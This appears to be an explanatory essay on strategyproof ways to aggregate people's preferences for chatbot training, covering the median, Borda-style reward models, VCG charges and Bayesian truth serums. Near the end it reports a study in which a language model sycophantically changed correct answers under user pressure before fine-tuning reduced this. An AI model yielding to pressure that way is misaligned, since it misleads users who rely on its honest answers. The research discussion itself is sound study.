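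The accuracy of people's beliefs about commercial platforms is much harder to check. *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (2020) points out that too little is publicly known about YouTube's system for researchers to compare users' beliefs with it.

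## The view that the aggregation rule must make exaggeration useless

Suppose five people share an assistant, and its developer asks each of them how blunt it should be on a scale from 0 to 10. Their ideal settings are 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9. If they all answer honestly and the developer sets the bluntness to the mean of their answers, it will be 4.8. The user whose ideal is 6 can get a setting closer to it by answering 10, which raises the mean to 5.6.

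The others can exaggerate too. The users at 2 and 3 want a gentler assistant and answer 0, while the users at 6 and 9 answer 10. The user at 4 then has to answer 0 to get the 4 she wants, because an honest answer would make the mean 4.8. The mean is now 4.0, and no user can get a better result by changing only their own answer. The developer sees three zeros and two tens, and can't tell the user who wanted 2 from the one who wanted 4.

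If the developer takes the median (the middle answer), the setting starts at 4 and stays there when the user at 6 answers 10. She could move it only by answering below 4, which would make the assistant even gentler. The users at 2 and 3 could only make it blunter, and the user at 4 already has what she wants, so nobody gains by lying.

People who take this view expect users to exaggerate whenever it helps them, so they want developers to choose aggregation rules under which it doesn't help. Such rules usually have a drawback. The median, for example, doesn't depend on how far anyone's ideal is from the middle. That does no harm if dissatisfaction grows in proportion to distance, since the five users' distances from the setting add up to 10 at the median and 10.8 at the honest mean. But if dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance, the median is worse, because the squared distances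 add up to 34 at the median and 30.8 at the honest mean.

### When the median works

The median is strategyproof here because the users' preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each user has one favourite setting and likes the others less the further they are from it on either side. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits Duncan Black with introducing single-peaked preferences in 1948 and showing that the median is strategyproof. Black also showed that the median beats any other setting in a two-way vote. In a vote between 4 and 5, for instance, the users at 2, 3 and 4 all choose 4.

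In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) worked out which other rules are strategyproof when each voter reports only a favourite point. If such a rule also treats all voters alike and never picks a setting that could be changed to everyone's benefit, it must take the median of the voters' answers and some fixed ballots that the designer adds in advance. For example, a developer who wants to lean towards a default of 5 could add two ballots at 5. If the voters answer 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9, the added ballots move the median from 4 to 5, and voters still gain nothing by exaggerating.

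The guarantee fails if someone's preferences have two peaks. Suppose the user at 9 likes an assistant to be either very blunt or gentle and finds anything in between evasive, so she prefers 3 to 4. She can lower the median from 4 to 3 by answering 0.

Chatbots are harder to protect from exaggeration than a bluntness dial, because they have many traits and their developers usually learn what people want from comparisons of answers.

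### How a useless answer can decide the result

Suppose five labellers compare three answers, A, B and C, two at a time. Three of them rank the answers A, B, C and the other two rank them B, A, C. If an answer gets a point each time a labeller prefers it to another answer, A gets 8 points, B gets 7 and C gets none. Voting theorists call this scoring rule the Borda count.

The two labellers who prefer B can change the winner by claiming to prefer C to A. A then has 6 points and B still has 7, so B wins. They don't need to lie about how A compares with B, and three of the five labellers still report that they prefer A to B. If only one of the two lied, A and B would tie at 7.

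The same error can occur in a reward model. A Bradley-Terry model with a separate score for each answer puts A 0.41 above B when fitted to the honest picks, but 0.31 below B when fitted to the false ones. Because the model uses the same score for A in every comparison, the labels that place C above A also lower A relative to B.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that standard preference learning gives annotators with different values an incentive to misreport. The incentive arises because a standard reward model implicitly combines their preferences by Borda count. The paper treats this as a case of "hidden context", which is anything that affects the labels but is missing from the training data, such as the annotator's identity.

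Their own remedy is to estimate a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. In their chatbot experiments, this method revealed hidden context in the data and made the models less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training. The method can show a developer that labellers disagree, but it doesn't by itself remove a labeller's reason to place C above A.

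### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Replacing the Borda count with another voting rule doesn't solve the problem in general. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that choose one of three or more options, where each option can win and voters may rank the options in any order. Any such rule that is strategyproof and involves no randomness is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins.

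The theorem doesn't apply to the median because single-peaked preferences rule out many rankings, or to a majority vote between two films because there are only two options. Researchers have looked for similar exceptions for chatbots by assuming limits on what people want, restricting what the system can do, using chance, or charging money.

### One labeller against ten

Kleine Buening and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) show how much harm a single strategic labeller can do. In their example, a method estimates how much weight each labeller gives to each feature of an answer, adds up the estimates and trains the chatbot to maximise the total.

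In a version with simple numbers, ten labellers care only about accuracy and give it a weight of 1. An eleventh cares only about rhyme and gives that a weight of 1. The largest weight the system allows is 10. Answer A scores 0.99 for accuracy and 0 for everything else. Answer B scores 0 for accuracy, 0.01 for rhyme and 1 for semicolons, which nobody cares about.

With honest labels, A is worth 9.9 to the group and B is worth 0.01. If the eleventh labeller pretends to care only about semicolons, with a weight of 10, the system scores B at 10 and chooses it over A. She gains 0.01 and the others lose 9.9. She never has to state a weight. If she picks the answer with more semicolons every time, the Bradley-Terry model will treat her consistency as a very strong preference.

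This example is extreme in two ways. The ten honest labellers' weights are only a tenth of the maximum, so one labeller who exaggerates can outweigh all of them. The method also estimates each labeller's weights separately, so her consistent picks count as a strong preference. If a developer pooled all the picks between A and B, her lie would only lower A's share from 71 to 66 per cent.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that labellers can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, a method that aims to satisfy the least satisfied labeller as far as possible. A labeller can pretend to dislike a feature she doesn't care about. The answer with that feature then seems to leave her badly off, so the system chooses the answer she wanted instead.

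### Why strategyproofness can cost so much

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that without further assumptions, any strategyproof training method for k labellers can do k times worse than the best policy. The proof treats an election as a training problem in which each labeller values her favourite answer at 1, her second choice at almost 1 and the rest at almost 0. A strategyproof training method then becomes a strategyproof voting rule, so the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies.

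Suppose nine of ten labellers like A best and see almost no value in B, while the tenth likes B best and A almost as much. A is worth nearly 10 in total and B about 1. A rule that always follows the tenth labeller picks B and achieves about a tenth of the possible value. A rule that only ever chooses between two fixed answers can do even worse, since there may be cases where nobody likes either.

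Choosing the dictator by lottery doesn't improve the guarantee. If ten labellers have different favourites but share a second choice that they like almost as much, the second choice is worth nearly 10 to the group. The lottery always picks one labeller's favourite instead, which is worth about 1.

With a thousand labellers, the guarantee drops to a thousandth of the best total. This figure is for the worst combination of preferences, so a strategyproof method may usually do better. But a developer who wants both strategyproofness and good results has to assume something about what people want or what the chatbot can do.

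### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an algorithm that makes such an assumption. They call it the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE is a maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights that makes a labeller's picks most probable. It works as follows:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights from her own comparisons.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights she is reporting. The region shrinks as she labels more comparisons.
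3. For every combination of weights from these regions, take the median of each feature's weight across labellers. This produces a set of possible medians.
4. Score each possible policy by the member of this set that makes it look worst.
5. Choose the policy with the best of these worst-case scores.

The semicolon trick does not work on this algorithm because ten of the eleven labellers give semicolons a weight of 0, so the median is 0 whether the eleventh reports 0 or 10.

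If the algorithm knew everyone's reported weights exactly, it would be fully strategyproof under the paper's assumptions. When it has to estimate them from a limited number of noisy comparisons, it is only approximately strategyproof. Someone who mildly likes warm answers may, by chance, pick enough cold ones that her estimated weight on warmth is negative. She can prevent this by exaggerating slightly and picking the warm answer every time.

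The possible gain from misreporting has the following bound, which holds with probability 1 − δ:

gain ≤ c · κ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here d is the number of features, k the number of labellers, n the number of comparisons each one labels, and c a constant. The factor κ is larger when a labeller's comparisons provide little information about some of the policies the system could adopt. Quadrupling the number of comparisons roughly halves the bound, as long as they cover the policies equally well.

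A second bound limits how far the chosen policy falls short of the best one. It has two terms, which grow roughly in proportion to √(d/k) and k√(d/n). More labellers shrink the first term but enlarge the second. To go from 100 labellers to 1,000 without enlarging the second term, a developer would need about a hundred times as many comparisons from each labeller. This is an upper bound, so the algorithm may need fewer comparisons. It still seems much better suited to a small team of paid labellers than to users who each leave an occasional thumbs-up.

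The first term is also a problem, because the proof assumes that the median weight approaches the mean as the number of labellers grows, which isn't true when preferences are lopsided. Suppose 60 per cent of labellers give emoji a weight of −1 and 40 per cent give them a weight of 4. The mean is 1, so the group as a whole would benefit from emoji, but the median is −1 however many labellers there are. The claim that the algorithm converges to the best policy therefore needs an extra condition, such as preferences being symmetric around their mean. The argument for strategyproofness doesn't depend on this step.

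### The assumption about what the chatbot can do

The algorithm also needs a strong assumption about the available policies. The average feature levels they can produce must fill a box, so that the developer can set each feature anywhere in its range without affecting the others. If the features are brevity and warmth, a policy must exist for every combination of the two.

Under this assumption, the system in effect takes a separate majority vote on each feature. It sets warmth to its maximum if the median weight on it is positive and to its minimum if the median is negative. A labeller who likes warmth can't make the result any warmer by exaggerating how much they like it.

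Without the box, a labeller can gain by lying even if the system has the exact reported weights. Suppose only two styles are possible. The balanced style scores 1/2 for brevity and 1/2 for warmth, while the terse style scores 3/4 for brevity and 0 for warmth. Three labellers give brevity and warmth weights of (4, 1), (6, 5) and (12, 4). The median weights are 6 and 4, so the balanced style wins with a score of 5 to the terse style's 4.5.

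The labeller with weights (4, 1) prefers the terse style, worth 3 to her, to the balanced style, worth 2.5. If she reports a brevity weight of 10, the median for brevity rises to 10. The terse style then scores 7.5 and the balanced style 7, so she gets the terse style.

Real answers often involve such trade-offs. For instance, a very short answer can't also be very thorough, and a cautious one can't comply with every request. The assumption is more plausible for traits like emoji use and British spelling, which a developer can change separately.

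### Voting query by query

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assume instead that a chatbot faces a series of queries and chooses between two answers to each. They describe a model by its "impact":

impact = average over queries of (p − 1/2) · (features of answer 1 − features of answer 2)

Here p is the probability that the model gives answer 1. A person's welfare is the sum of her feature weights, each multiplied by the matching entry of the impact. A model that tosses a coin on every query has zero impact, so a person with negative welfare would be better off with that model.

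This description makes welfare a simple weighted sum, which lets them use older results from economics, including one about menus. They prove that a rule is strategyproof exactly when it is equivalent to offering each person a menu of outcomes that depends only on what the others report, and then giving her the outcome on the menu that she ranks highest in her own report.

In the bluntness example, where the other users are at 2, 3, 6 and 9, the median lets the user at 4 get any setting from 3 to 6, and an honest report gets her exactly 4. The mean lets her get any setting from 4 to 6, but she has to report 0 to get 4. If she honestly reports 4, she gets 4.8, so the mean doesn't give her the available setting that her report ranks highest.

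Wojtowicz and colleagues then describe a family of strategyproof rules that use a separate vote for each query. The system uses each person's reported weights to work out which answer she prefers, and another vote for an answer must never make the model less likely to give it. A simple majority vote is one example. Only the side a person takes counts, so she can't gain by exaggerating how strongly she feels.

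Random dictatorship belongs to the same family. For each query, the system picks a person at random, with probabilities fixed in advance, and gives the answer that person prefers. If everyone has the same chance of being picked and 60 of 100 people prefer answer 1, the system gives it 60 per cent of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can give each person the same expected welfare as the lottery would, or come as close to it as the developer likes, so the developer doesn't have to run the lottery or keep a separate model for each person.

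The probabilities must not depend on what people report. If users could increase their chances by leaving more thumbs-up ratings, for instance, they would have a reason to rate answers they had no opinion about.

### Why this doesn't contradict the k-fold bound

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that no strategyproof method can guarantee more than a small share of the best possible welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that strategyproof rules exist, but don't claim that these rules guarantee good results. They also prove that one such rule, random dictatorship, can do arbitrarily badly.

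Suppose nine users prefer answer 1 by 1 point each, and a tenth prefers answer 2 by 10 points. Always giving answer 2 is best for the group, with total welfare 0.5 points higher than under a coin toss. Random dictatorship gives answer 1 nine times out of ten. Compared with the coin toss, the nine users gain 0.4 points each and the tenth loses 4, so the group is 0.4 points worse off.

Voting query by query can avoid dictatorship because each vote has only two options and people's welfare adds up across queries. A real chatbot chooses each answer from a vast number of possibilities, so it is unclear how much of the guarantee would hold. The guarantee also depends on a fixed list of features. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that it holds only approximately if the list omits something people care about, or if training changes how the model represents answers.

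They estimated welfare from real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the last from 2,387 annotators. Random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare in all four cases. Small groups with intense preferences and large groups with weak opposing ones were too rare to cause the worst case. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which features were good but disagreed about how much they mattered. These results are encouraging about how much welfare a strategyproof rule would give up. But the choices came from existing datasets, so the results don't show how people would answer if these rules decided the outcome.

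Random dictatorship still left some of the chatbot annotators worse off than a coin toss would have. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to set a minimum level of welfare for everyone by giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. They don't claim this version is strategyproof, and the extra weight gives people an obvious reason to overstate how badly an outcome would hurt them.

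### A result that seems to clear ordinary training

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that ordinary reward learning from pooled labels can be strategyproof, but only if labellers always pick the answer they prefer, without random errors, and the chatbot later faces the same mix of queries as in training. This result seems to contradict the finding of Siththaranjan and colleagues that annotators have an incentive to misreport.

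Whether the lie helps the liars depends on how the system uses the scores. In the example with answers A, B and C, the two liars gain if the system gives only the top-scoring answer, because their lie changes that answer from A to B. Suppose instead that the system faces all three pairs equally often and chooses between the answers in each pair with the probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula. The lie then raises B's chance against A from 40 to 58 per cent. But it also makes the system choose C over A 22 per cent of the time and C over B 18 per cent of the time, neither of which happened before. If each step in their ranking is worth the same to the liars, these losses are about three times as large as the gain.

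Because training pushes a chatbot towards high-scoring answers, it would rarely give a bad answer like C. This behaviour is closer to picking the top-scoring answer, so the Borda result is probably the better guide to real labellers' incentives.

### Charging each group for its effect on others

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, use money instead. In their setup, several groups, such as a company's departments or a city's hospitals, share one fine-tuned model. Each group reports its size and a reward model that describes what it wants. The provider then trains the model to maximise the groups' total value, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the original model.

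Without charges, groups nearly always have a reason to lie. If a group sees at least a little value in every answer but doesn't value them all equally, it can gain by understating the value of the one it likes least, which makes the trained model less likely to give that answer. Sun and colleagues prove that this works whatever the other groups report.

Their solution extends the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, a standard tool in auction theory. Each group pays for the loss its presence causes the others:

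charge = the others' total in the model they would get without the group − their total in the actual model

Both totals include the penalty for drift. Suppose a legal and a marketing department have to choose between three versions of a model, with these values in thousands of dollars (the penalty is left out to keep the example simple):

| Version | Legal | Marketing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 9 | 0 | 9 |
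| Balanced | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Playful | 0 | 8 | 8 |

With honest reports, the provider chooses the balanced version. Without the legal department, marketing would get the playful version, which is worth 8 to it, instead of the balanced one, which is worth 5. The legal department therefore pays 3 and has a net gain of 3. If the legal department claims that the cautious version is worth 12, the provider chooses that version. The department then gets a model worth 9 but pays 8, so its net gain falls to 1.

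The charge works by making each group take the others' losses into account. A group's net gain equals the true total for everyone minus an amount that its report can't affect, so it does best when the provider maximises the true total. Sun and colleagues prove that honesty is optimal whatever the others report, that no honest group loses by taking part, and that charges are never negative. For common training methods, any other payment rule that makes honesty optimal can differ from this one only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report.

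They tested the charges on Llama-2 7B, a small open language model, with two simulated groups. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. Without charges, a group gained by overstating its size or exaggerating its differences from the other group. With charges, honest reporting did best in every setting they report. Reward models stood in for the groups, so the tests confirm that the arithmetic works on a real model but don't show how people would react to the charges.

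Developers can also train a payment rule instead of deriving one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes how researchers do this for auctions, by penalising a neural network for "regret", the most a participant could gain by lying. To measure regret, they have to search for the most profitable lie. If the search misses it, the trained rule looks safer than it is, and a participant who finds the lie can profit from it.

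### Would charges work in practice?

The calculations take a lot of compute because, in principle, the provider has to train another model for each group to find out what the others would get without it. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can use checkpoints saved during the main training run, which adds almost no computation but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. It can also run the additional training only part of the way, which keeps the guarantee but can produce negative charges, meaning the provider has to pay the group.

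This may be acceptable for ten hospitals, which are probably paying for the model already and each have enough influence for the charge to matter. It seems unworkable for a chatbot with millions of users. A single user's effect on the others would usually be too small to measure, and collecting the charge would cost more than the charge itself. Many people would also stop rating answers if they might have to pay. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider financial incentives often impractical, which is one reason they chose a median instead.

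Charges can also give richer groups more influence. The provider adds up values in money, and a rich hospital may honestly value a small improvement at more than a poor one can afford to pay for a large improvement. Honest reports reflect willingness to pay, which is a poor measure of need when budgets differ widely. The guarantee also doesn't cover groups that coordinate their reports.

### Paying in influence instead of money

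Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, avoid charges by adjusting how much each worker's labels count. They have in mind a navigation app whose language model describes traffic. In each round, workers report how likely it is that one of two descriptions is right, for example that a road is congested. The app trains its model on a weighted average of their reports and later learns the truth from sensors in the road. It then multiplies each worker's weight by:

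1 − α · (report − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the description was right and 0 if it wasn't, and α is a small number that sets how quickly weights change. When a round has several questions, the app averages the squared errors.

A worker who wants as much influence as possible does best by reporting what she believes. Suppose she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of congestion. Her expected squared error is 0.24 if she reports 0.6 and 0.40 if she reports 1. Other ways to reward accuracy can encourage exaggeration. Hao and Duan give the example of a rule that sets a worker's weight to 1 if her report is within 0.2 of the outcome, to 0.5 if it is within 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. An honest report of 0.6 then gives her an expected weight of 0.3, but a report of 0.8 or more gives her 0.6.

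The scheme improves on the median by using workers' track records to determine whom to trust. The median doesn't use those records, so it can keep making errors that the best worker would have avoided. Hao and Duan prove that their scheme's extra error compared with relying on the best worker from the start grows only with the square root of the number of rounds.

This guarantee may take a long time to become meaningful. With 50 workers, the bound on the average extra error is 0.42 per round after 100 rounds and 0.04 after 10,000, where the largest possible error is 1. If each round lasts a week, as in their example, 10,000 rounds would take about 190 years. The scheme may well learn faster than the bound guarantees.

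The scheme also assumes that workers care about their weight but not about what the model does with their labels. A shopkeeper who wants less traffic outside her shop might give up some future influence to report a jam that isn't there.

Above all, the app needs a way to check reports against what actually happened. Road sensors can show whether there was a jam, but a developer can't verify a user's complaint that an answer was too blunt. To reward honesty in reports like this, the developer has to compare them with what other people say.

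## The view that honesty can be paid for: the Bayesian truth serum

When a developer pays users for agreeing with one another, users who found a chatbot's answer too blunt earn more by not complaining if they think most people liked it.

Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed a way round this in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*, published in *Science* in 2004. The developer asks each user whether the answer was too blunt and what percentage of users will say yes. Under Prelec's rule, a minority opinion can earn more than a majority one if it turns out to be more common than users predicted.

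### The score

A respondent who gives answer k receives:

score = ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α · Σⱼ x̄ⱼ · ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, x̄ₖ is the share of respondents who gave answer k, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of the shares that all respondents predicted for it. (The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product.) In the second term, j runs through all possible answers, x̄ⱼ is the actual share of each, and yⱼ is the share this respondent predicted. The designer chooses the weight α, which must be above zero.

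The first term is the information score. If 60 per cent of users say yes and the geometric mean of their predictions is 42.5 per cent, everyone who says yes gets ln(0.6/0.425), or 0.34. The second term, the prediction score, is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other, and a respondent maximises it by reporting the shares she expects.

In a large group, one person's answer hardly changes the shares, and her prediction hardly changes the geometric mean, so she can choose her answer and her prediction separately.

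If α is 1, everyone's scores add up to zero. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) describes the result as a competitive contest. Some respondents will have negative scores, so a developer who doesn't want to collect money from users has to pay everyone a flat fee as well.

### Why people expect their own opinion to be surprisingly common

Suppose everyone knows that the share of users who find the answer too blunt is equally likely to be 60 or 20 per cent. A user who found it too blunt can treat her own reaction as evidence. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the share is 60 per cent rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75 per cent, so she predicts that 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50 per cent will say yes. A user who didn't find it too blunt gives the higher share a one in three chance, and predicts 33.3 per cent.

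The yes-person expects a larger share of yes answers than the no-people do, even though she doesn't think she is in the majority. The no-people's low predictions pull the mean prediction below hers, so she expects the actual share of yes answers to exceed that mean. In the same way, a no-person expects 66.7 per cent to say no, while yes-people predict 50.

In a large group where everyone else is honest, the information scores are:

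| Actual share of yes | Chance, to a yes-person | Chance, to a no-person | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 33% | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| 20% | 25% | 67% | −0.59 | 0.24 |

Yes-people and no-people therefore both expect to score higher by telling the truth. A yes-person expects about 0.11 for answering yes and −0.19 for answering no, while a no-person expects about 0.05 for answering no and −0.28 for answering yes.

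The general proof is easier to follow if you imagine an observer who knows the possible shares, hears one random respondent's answer and then hears yours. Your information score depends on how much your answer raises the probability that the observer gives to the actual share. Suppose the actual share is 60 per cent and you say yes. Your answer raises that probability from 33 to 60 per cent if the first answer was no, and from 75 to 90 per cent if it was yes. The logs of these proportional increases are 0.59 and 0.18. Their average, weighted by how often the first answer is no (40 per cent of the time) or yes (60 per cent), is 0.34, as in the table.

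A logarithmic score has its highest expected value when the forecast matches your own beliefs. Those beliefs rest partly on your real reaction, so you want the observer to learn it. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) shortens Prelec's proof by treating the score as a measure of information, which nobody can increase by garbling the answers.

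### What happens when the assumptions fail

The serum assumes a common prior, meaning that people all agree on how likely each possible share is before they consult their own reactions. Suppose one user who found the answer too blunt has seen an internal poll that puts the share at 20 per cent. She now expects −0.59 for saying yes and 0.24 for saying no, so she hides her complaint. Smaller disagreements do no harm here, because she will still answer honestly if she gives the higher share at least a 55 per cent chance. Under the common prior, she would have given it 75 per cent.

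The serum also needs a large group. Witkowski and Parkes (2012), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, prove that it can reward lying with only three respondents. In their example, one respondent expects a total score of −0.45 if she is honest and 0.30 if she lies.

The trouble comes from the version of the formula for finite groups, which compares each respondent with every other respondent in turn and leaves both out of the averages. In a group of three, only one person's answer remains. The formula then adds an imaginary yes and an imaginary no, to avoid dividing by zero or taking its logarithm, so the "actual" share of yes can only be 1/3 or 2/3. This makes the rarer answer look more common than it is. In the bluntness example, someone in a group of three whose true answer is no expects an information score of −0.14 per comparison for telling the truth and 0.10 for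 lying. Telling the truth gives her the higher expected score only once there are six respondents. That threshold depends on the prior, which the developer doesn't know, so the developer can't be sure how many respondents are enough.

The third assumption is that a person's opinion is evidence about other people's opinions. If everyone knows that exactly 30 per cent of users are under 25, they all predict 30 per cent. Then the information score is zero whichever age a user claims, and she has no reason to tell the truth. A developer who publishes running totals of yes and no answers creates the same problem. The assumption also fails for someone who thinks her taste is the opposite of everyone else's, because she may expect her opinion to be rarer than other people predict.

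Even when all three assumptions hold, honesty is only one equilibrium among several. If all respondents said "yes" when they meant "no", and the reverse, they would score exactly what honest respondents score. The finite version also has an uninformative equilibrium in which everyone says "yes", predicts that nearly everyone will, and scores zero. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) warns that the serum has dishonest equilibria in which respondents score at least as well as they would in the honest one. The honest equilibrium has the highest average information score, but when α is 1 the average total score is zero in every equilibrium, so the group as a whole gains nothing by choosing it.

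### The robust version for small groups

Witkowski and Parkes keep both questions but change the payment so that honesty is an equilibrium in any group of three or more. Their rule compares each respondent with two others, a reference and a peer. It takes the reference's prediction, moves it up if the respondent said yes and down if she said no, and treats the result as a forecast of the peer's answer. The move is as large as it can be while keeping both possible results between 0 and 1. A forecast y earns:

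2y − y² if the peer says yes

1 − y² if the peer says no

The rule scores the respondent's own prediction in the same way and adds the two scores together.

The no-person who gained by lying in a group of three now does better by telling the truth. If her reference also said no and predicted 33.3 per cent, saying no makes the forecast 0 and saying yes makes it 66.7 per cent. When two people have both said no, the peer has a 28 per cent chance of saying yes, which is closer to 0, so she does better by saying no. If her reference said yes and predicted 50 per cent, saying no makes the forecast 0 and saying yes makes it 100 per cent. The peer's chance of saying yes is then 44 per cent, so no is better again. Over both cases, she expects 0.67 for the truth and 0.58 for the lie.

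The argument works because this quadratic formula always gives the higher expected score to the forecast closer to a person's true belief, which logarithmic scores don't always do. The quadratic formula also keeps every total between 0 and 2, so nobody owes money, whereas the original serum can impose an unlimited penalty on someone who predicts 0 or 100 per cent. A developer can score people in groups of three as they arrive and publish each group's answers straight away.

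The robust version still requires a common prior and a prediction from everyone, and it handles only yes-or-no questions. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2013) extended it to questions with more than two answers. The extended rule requires people who hold an opinion to predict a higher share for it than people who don't.

Two answers can also be too few to capture what people feel. Users may find a reply anything from slightly curt to insulting, and each has to decide where "too blunt" begins. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) finds that under the robust rule, people settle on a cut-off that depends on what they expect others to believe. That cut-off may differ from the one the developer intended.

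Witkowski and Parkes also found a way to do without a common prior, but it requires questioning people before and after they form their opinion. A music service could ask a listener what she expects others to think of a song before she plays it, but a pollster can't question someone before they form a political view they have already held for years.

Small-group guarantees may matter less when the respondents are not people. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, had a language model answer each true-or-false question several times and predict each time how its other answers would split. They used the original serum's score as a training reward. After training, the model changed its answer under pressure from a user 4 per cent of the time, down from 23 per cent, and its accuracy under that pressure rose from 80 to 93 per cent. The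 robust version has a better guarantee for small groups, but it didn't reduce sycophancy. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the improvement came from the extra reward for rarer answers rather than from honesty being an equilibrium. If so, their result is weak evidence that the serum would make people more honest.

### Choice-matching

Predicting other people's answers is hard work. *Eliciting health beliefs* counts the mental effort and the opacity of the payment among the serum's practical drawbacks. Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019), in *Honesty via Choice-Matching*, offer a simpler rule that works for any number of answers and lets most respondents skip the prediction:

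payment = λ · (own prediction score) + (1 − λ) · (average prediction score of the others who gave the same answer)

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. A respondent who chooses an answer in effect chooses whose predictions to depend on. She does best by joining the people who think as she does, because she believes their predictions are the most accurate.

In the bluntness example, with a large group, a yes-person expects a squared error of 0.03 from the yes-people's prediction of 50 per cent and 0.06 from the no-people's prediction of 33.3 per cent, so she says yes. A no-person expects an error of 0.04 if she says no and 0.06 if she says yes, so she says no.

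A respondent receives the payment only if the other respondents between them chose every available answer. This removes the reward for everybody agreeing to say "yes", since "no" would then be missing. It also means the group must have at least two more members than the question has answers. On a ten-point scale with a rarely used bottom grade, respondents might often go unpaid, which would weaken their incentive to be honest.

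The proof again assumes a common prior, and that people with the same opinion make the same prediction. Cvitanić and colleagues show that a looser condition is enough: a respondent's expectations must be closer to those of people who share her opinion than to those of people who don't. This condition can fail if one group is better informed. For example, someone answering a question about her job might claim to be a labour economist, because labour economists probably know best how many people work in each occupation.

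An earlier rule, the divergence-based serum, uses a similar idea but penalises people who give the same answer but different predictions. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that honesty is an equilibrium of that rule in groups of any size covered by its model. But according to Cvitanić and colleagues, the rule also has dishonest equilibria that pay everyone more than honesty does. With choice-matching, if people with the same opinion behave alike, every equilibrium in which each respondent would strictly lose by deviating is either honest or a consistent swap of labels.

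Choice-matching can also replace the prediction with a real choice. Cvitanić and colleagues describe a company that asks people to rate a trial product and then to pick their favourite from a list of existing ones. Each person receives either the product she picked or one picked by a randomly chosen person who gave the same rating.

A music service could do this with a new song and a choice of free albums. A listener who disliked the song but praised it would risk getting an album that the song's fans chose. Many recommenders already use ratings in a similar way, and both methods can fail for the same reason. A listener who hated the song but shared its fans' taste in albums would get a better album by praising it.

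### Bayesian markets

*Bayesian markets to elicit private information* (Baillon, 2017) replaces the prediction with a bet on an asset whose value is the share of respondents who answer yes. Respondents who answer yes may buy the asset, and those who answer no may sell it, at a price that a computer draws at random. The organiser takes the other side of each trade, but sells only if most of those who answered no are willing to sell at that price, and buys only if most of those who answered yes are willing to buy.

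In the bluntness example, a yes-person thinks the asset is worth 0.50 and a no-person thinks it is worth 0.33. If everyone else is honest, trades happen only at prices between these two values. A yes-person who says yes can buy for less than 0.50 and expects a profit. If she says no, she can only sell, at an expected loss. She would sell above 0.50, but the yes-people won't buy at that price, so the organiser won't trade and she earns nothing by lying.

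Respondents only need to decide whether to trade, and they can work out their own payment once they know the price and the result. In the uninformative equilibrium where everyone says yes, nobody earns anything because there are no sellers. Baillon also gives a version for as few as four people, in which each person bets on the answers of three others and the organiser cancels the trade if those three agree.

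The organiser has to subsidise the market. If 600 of 1,000 users say yes and the price is 0.40, the buyers gain 120 units and the sellers lose 80, so she pays the remaining 40. The reward for honesty can still be small. The expected profit is half the squared difference between the two groups' valuations, or about 0.014 here. If the asset paid ten dollars times the share of yes answers, the expected profit would be about 14 cents.

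Bayesian markets work only if people who say yes expect a higher share of yes answers than people who say no do. Baillon shows that the markets still work when people disagree somewhat about the prior. He advises against using them for shameful behaviour, where people tend to underestimate how many others do the same. The markets allow only two answers, although an organiser with a large enough sample can split it into groups and ask each group about a different option.

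Researchers have since adapted the idea to questions that take effort to answer or whose answers never become known. In *Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information* (2024), Baillon, Peker and van der Zee let respondents decide whether to make the effort to form an opinion before they trade. Baillon, Tereick and Wang (2025), in *Follow the money, not the majority*, use a related market to combine people's judgments about events whose outcome nobody will learn. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, pay most forecasters according to the forecast of the last participant, who has seen all the earlier forecasts. Their market suits a disputed fact, such as whether a post is misinformation, better than a user's private reaction to a reply.

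Respondents in a Bayesian market could still all swap yes and no without losing money. Baillon considers this unlikely because the true answer comes to mind first, and each person knows the same is true for the others. That seems reasonable for strangers who can't confer. He is more cautious about people who have another reason to lie. A user who badly wants a gentler chatbot, for example, may think changing its behaviour is worth more than 14 cents.

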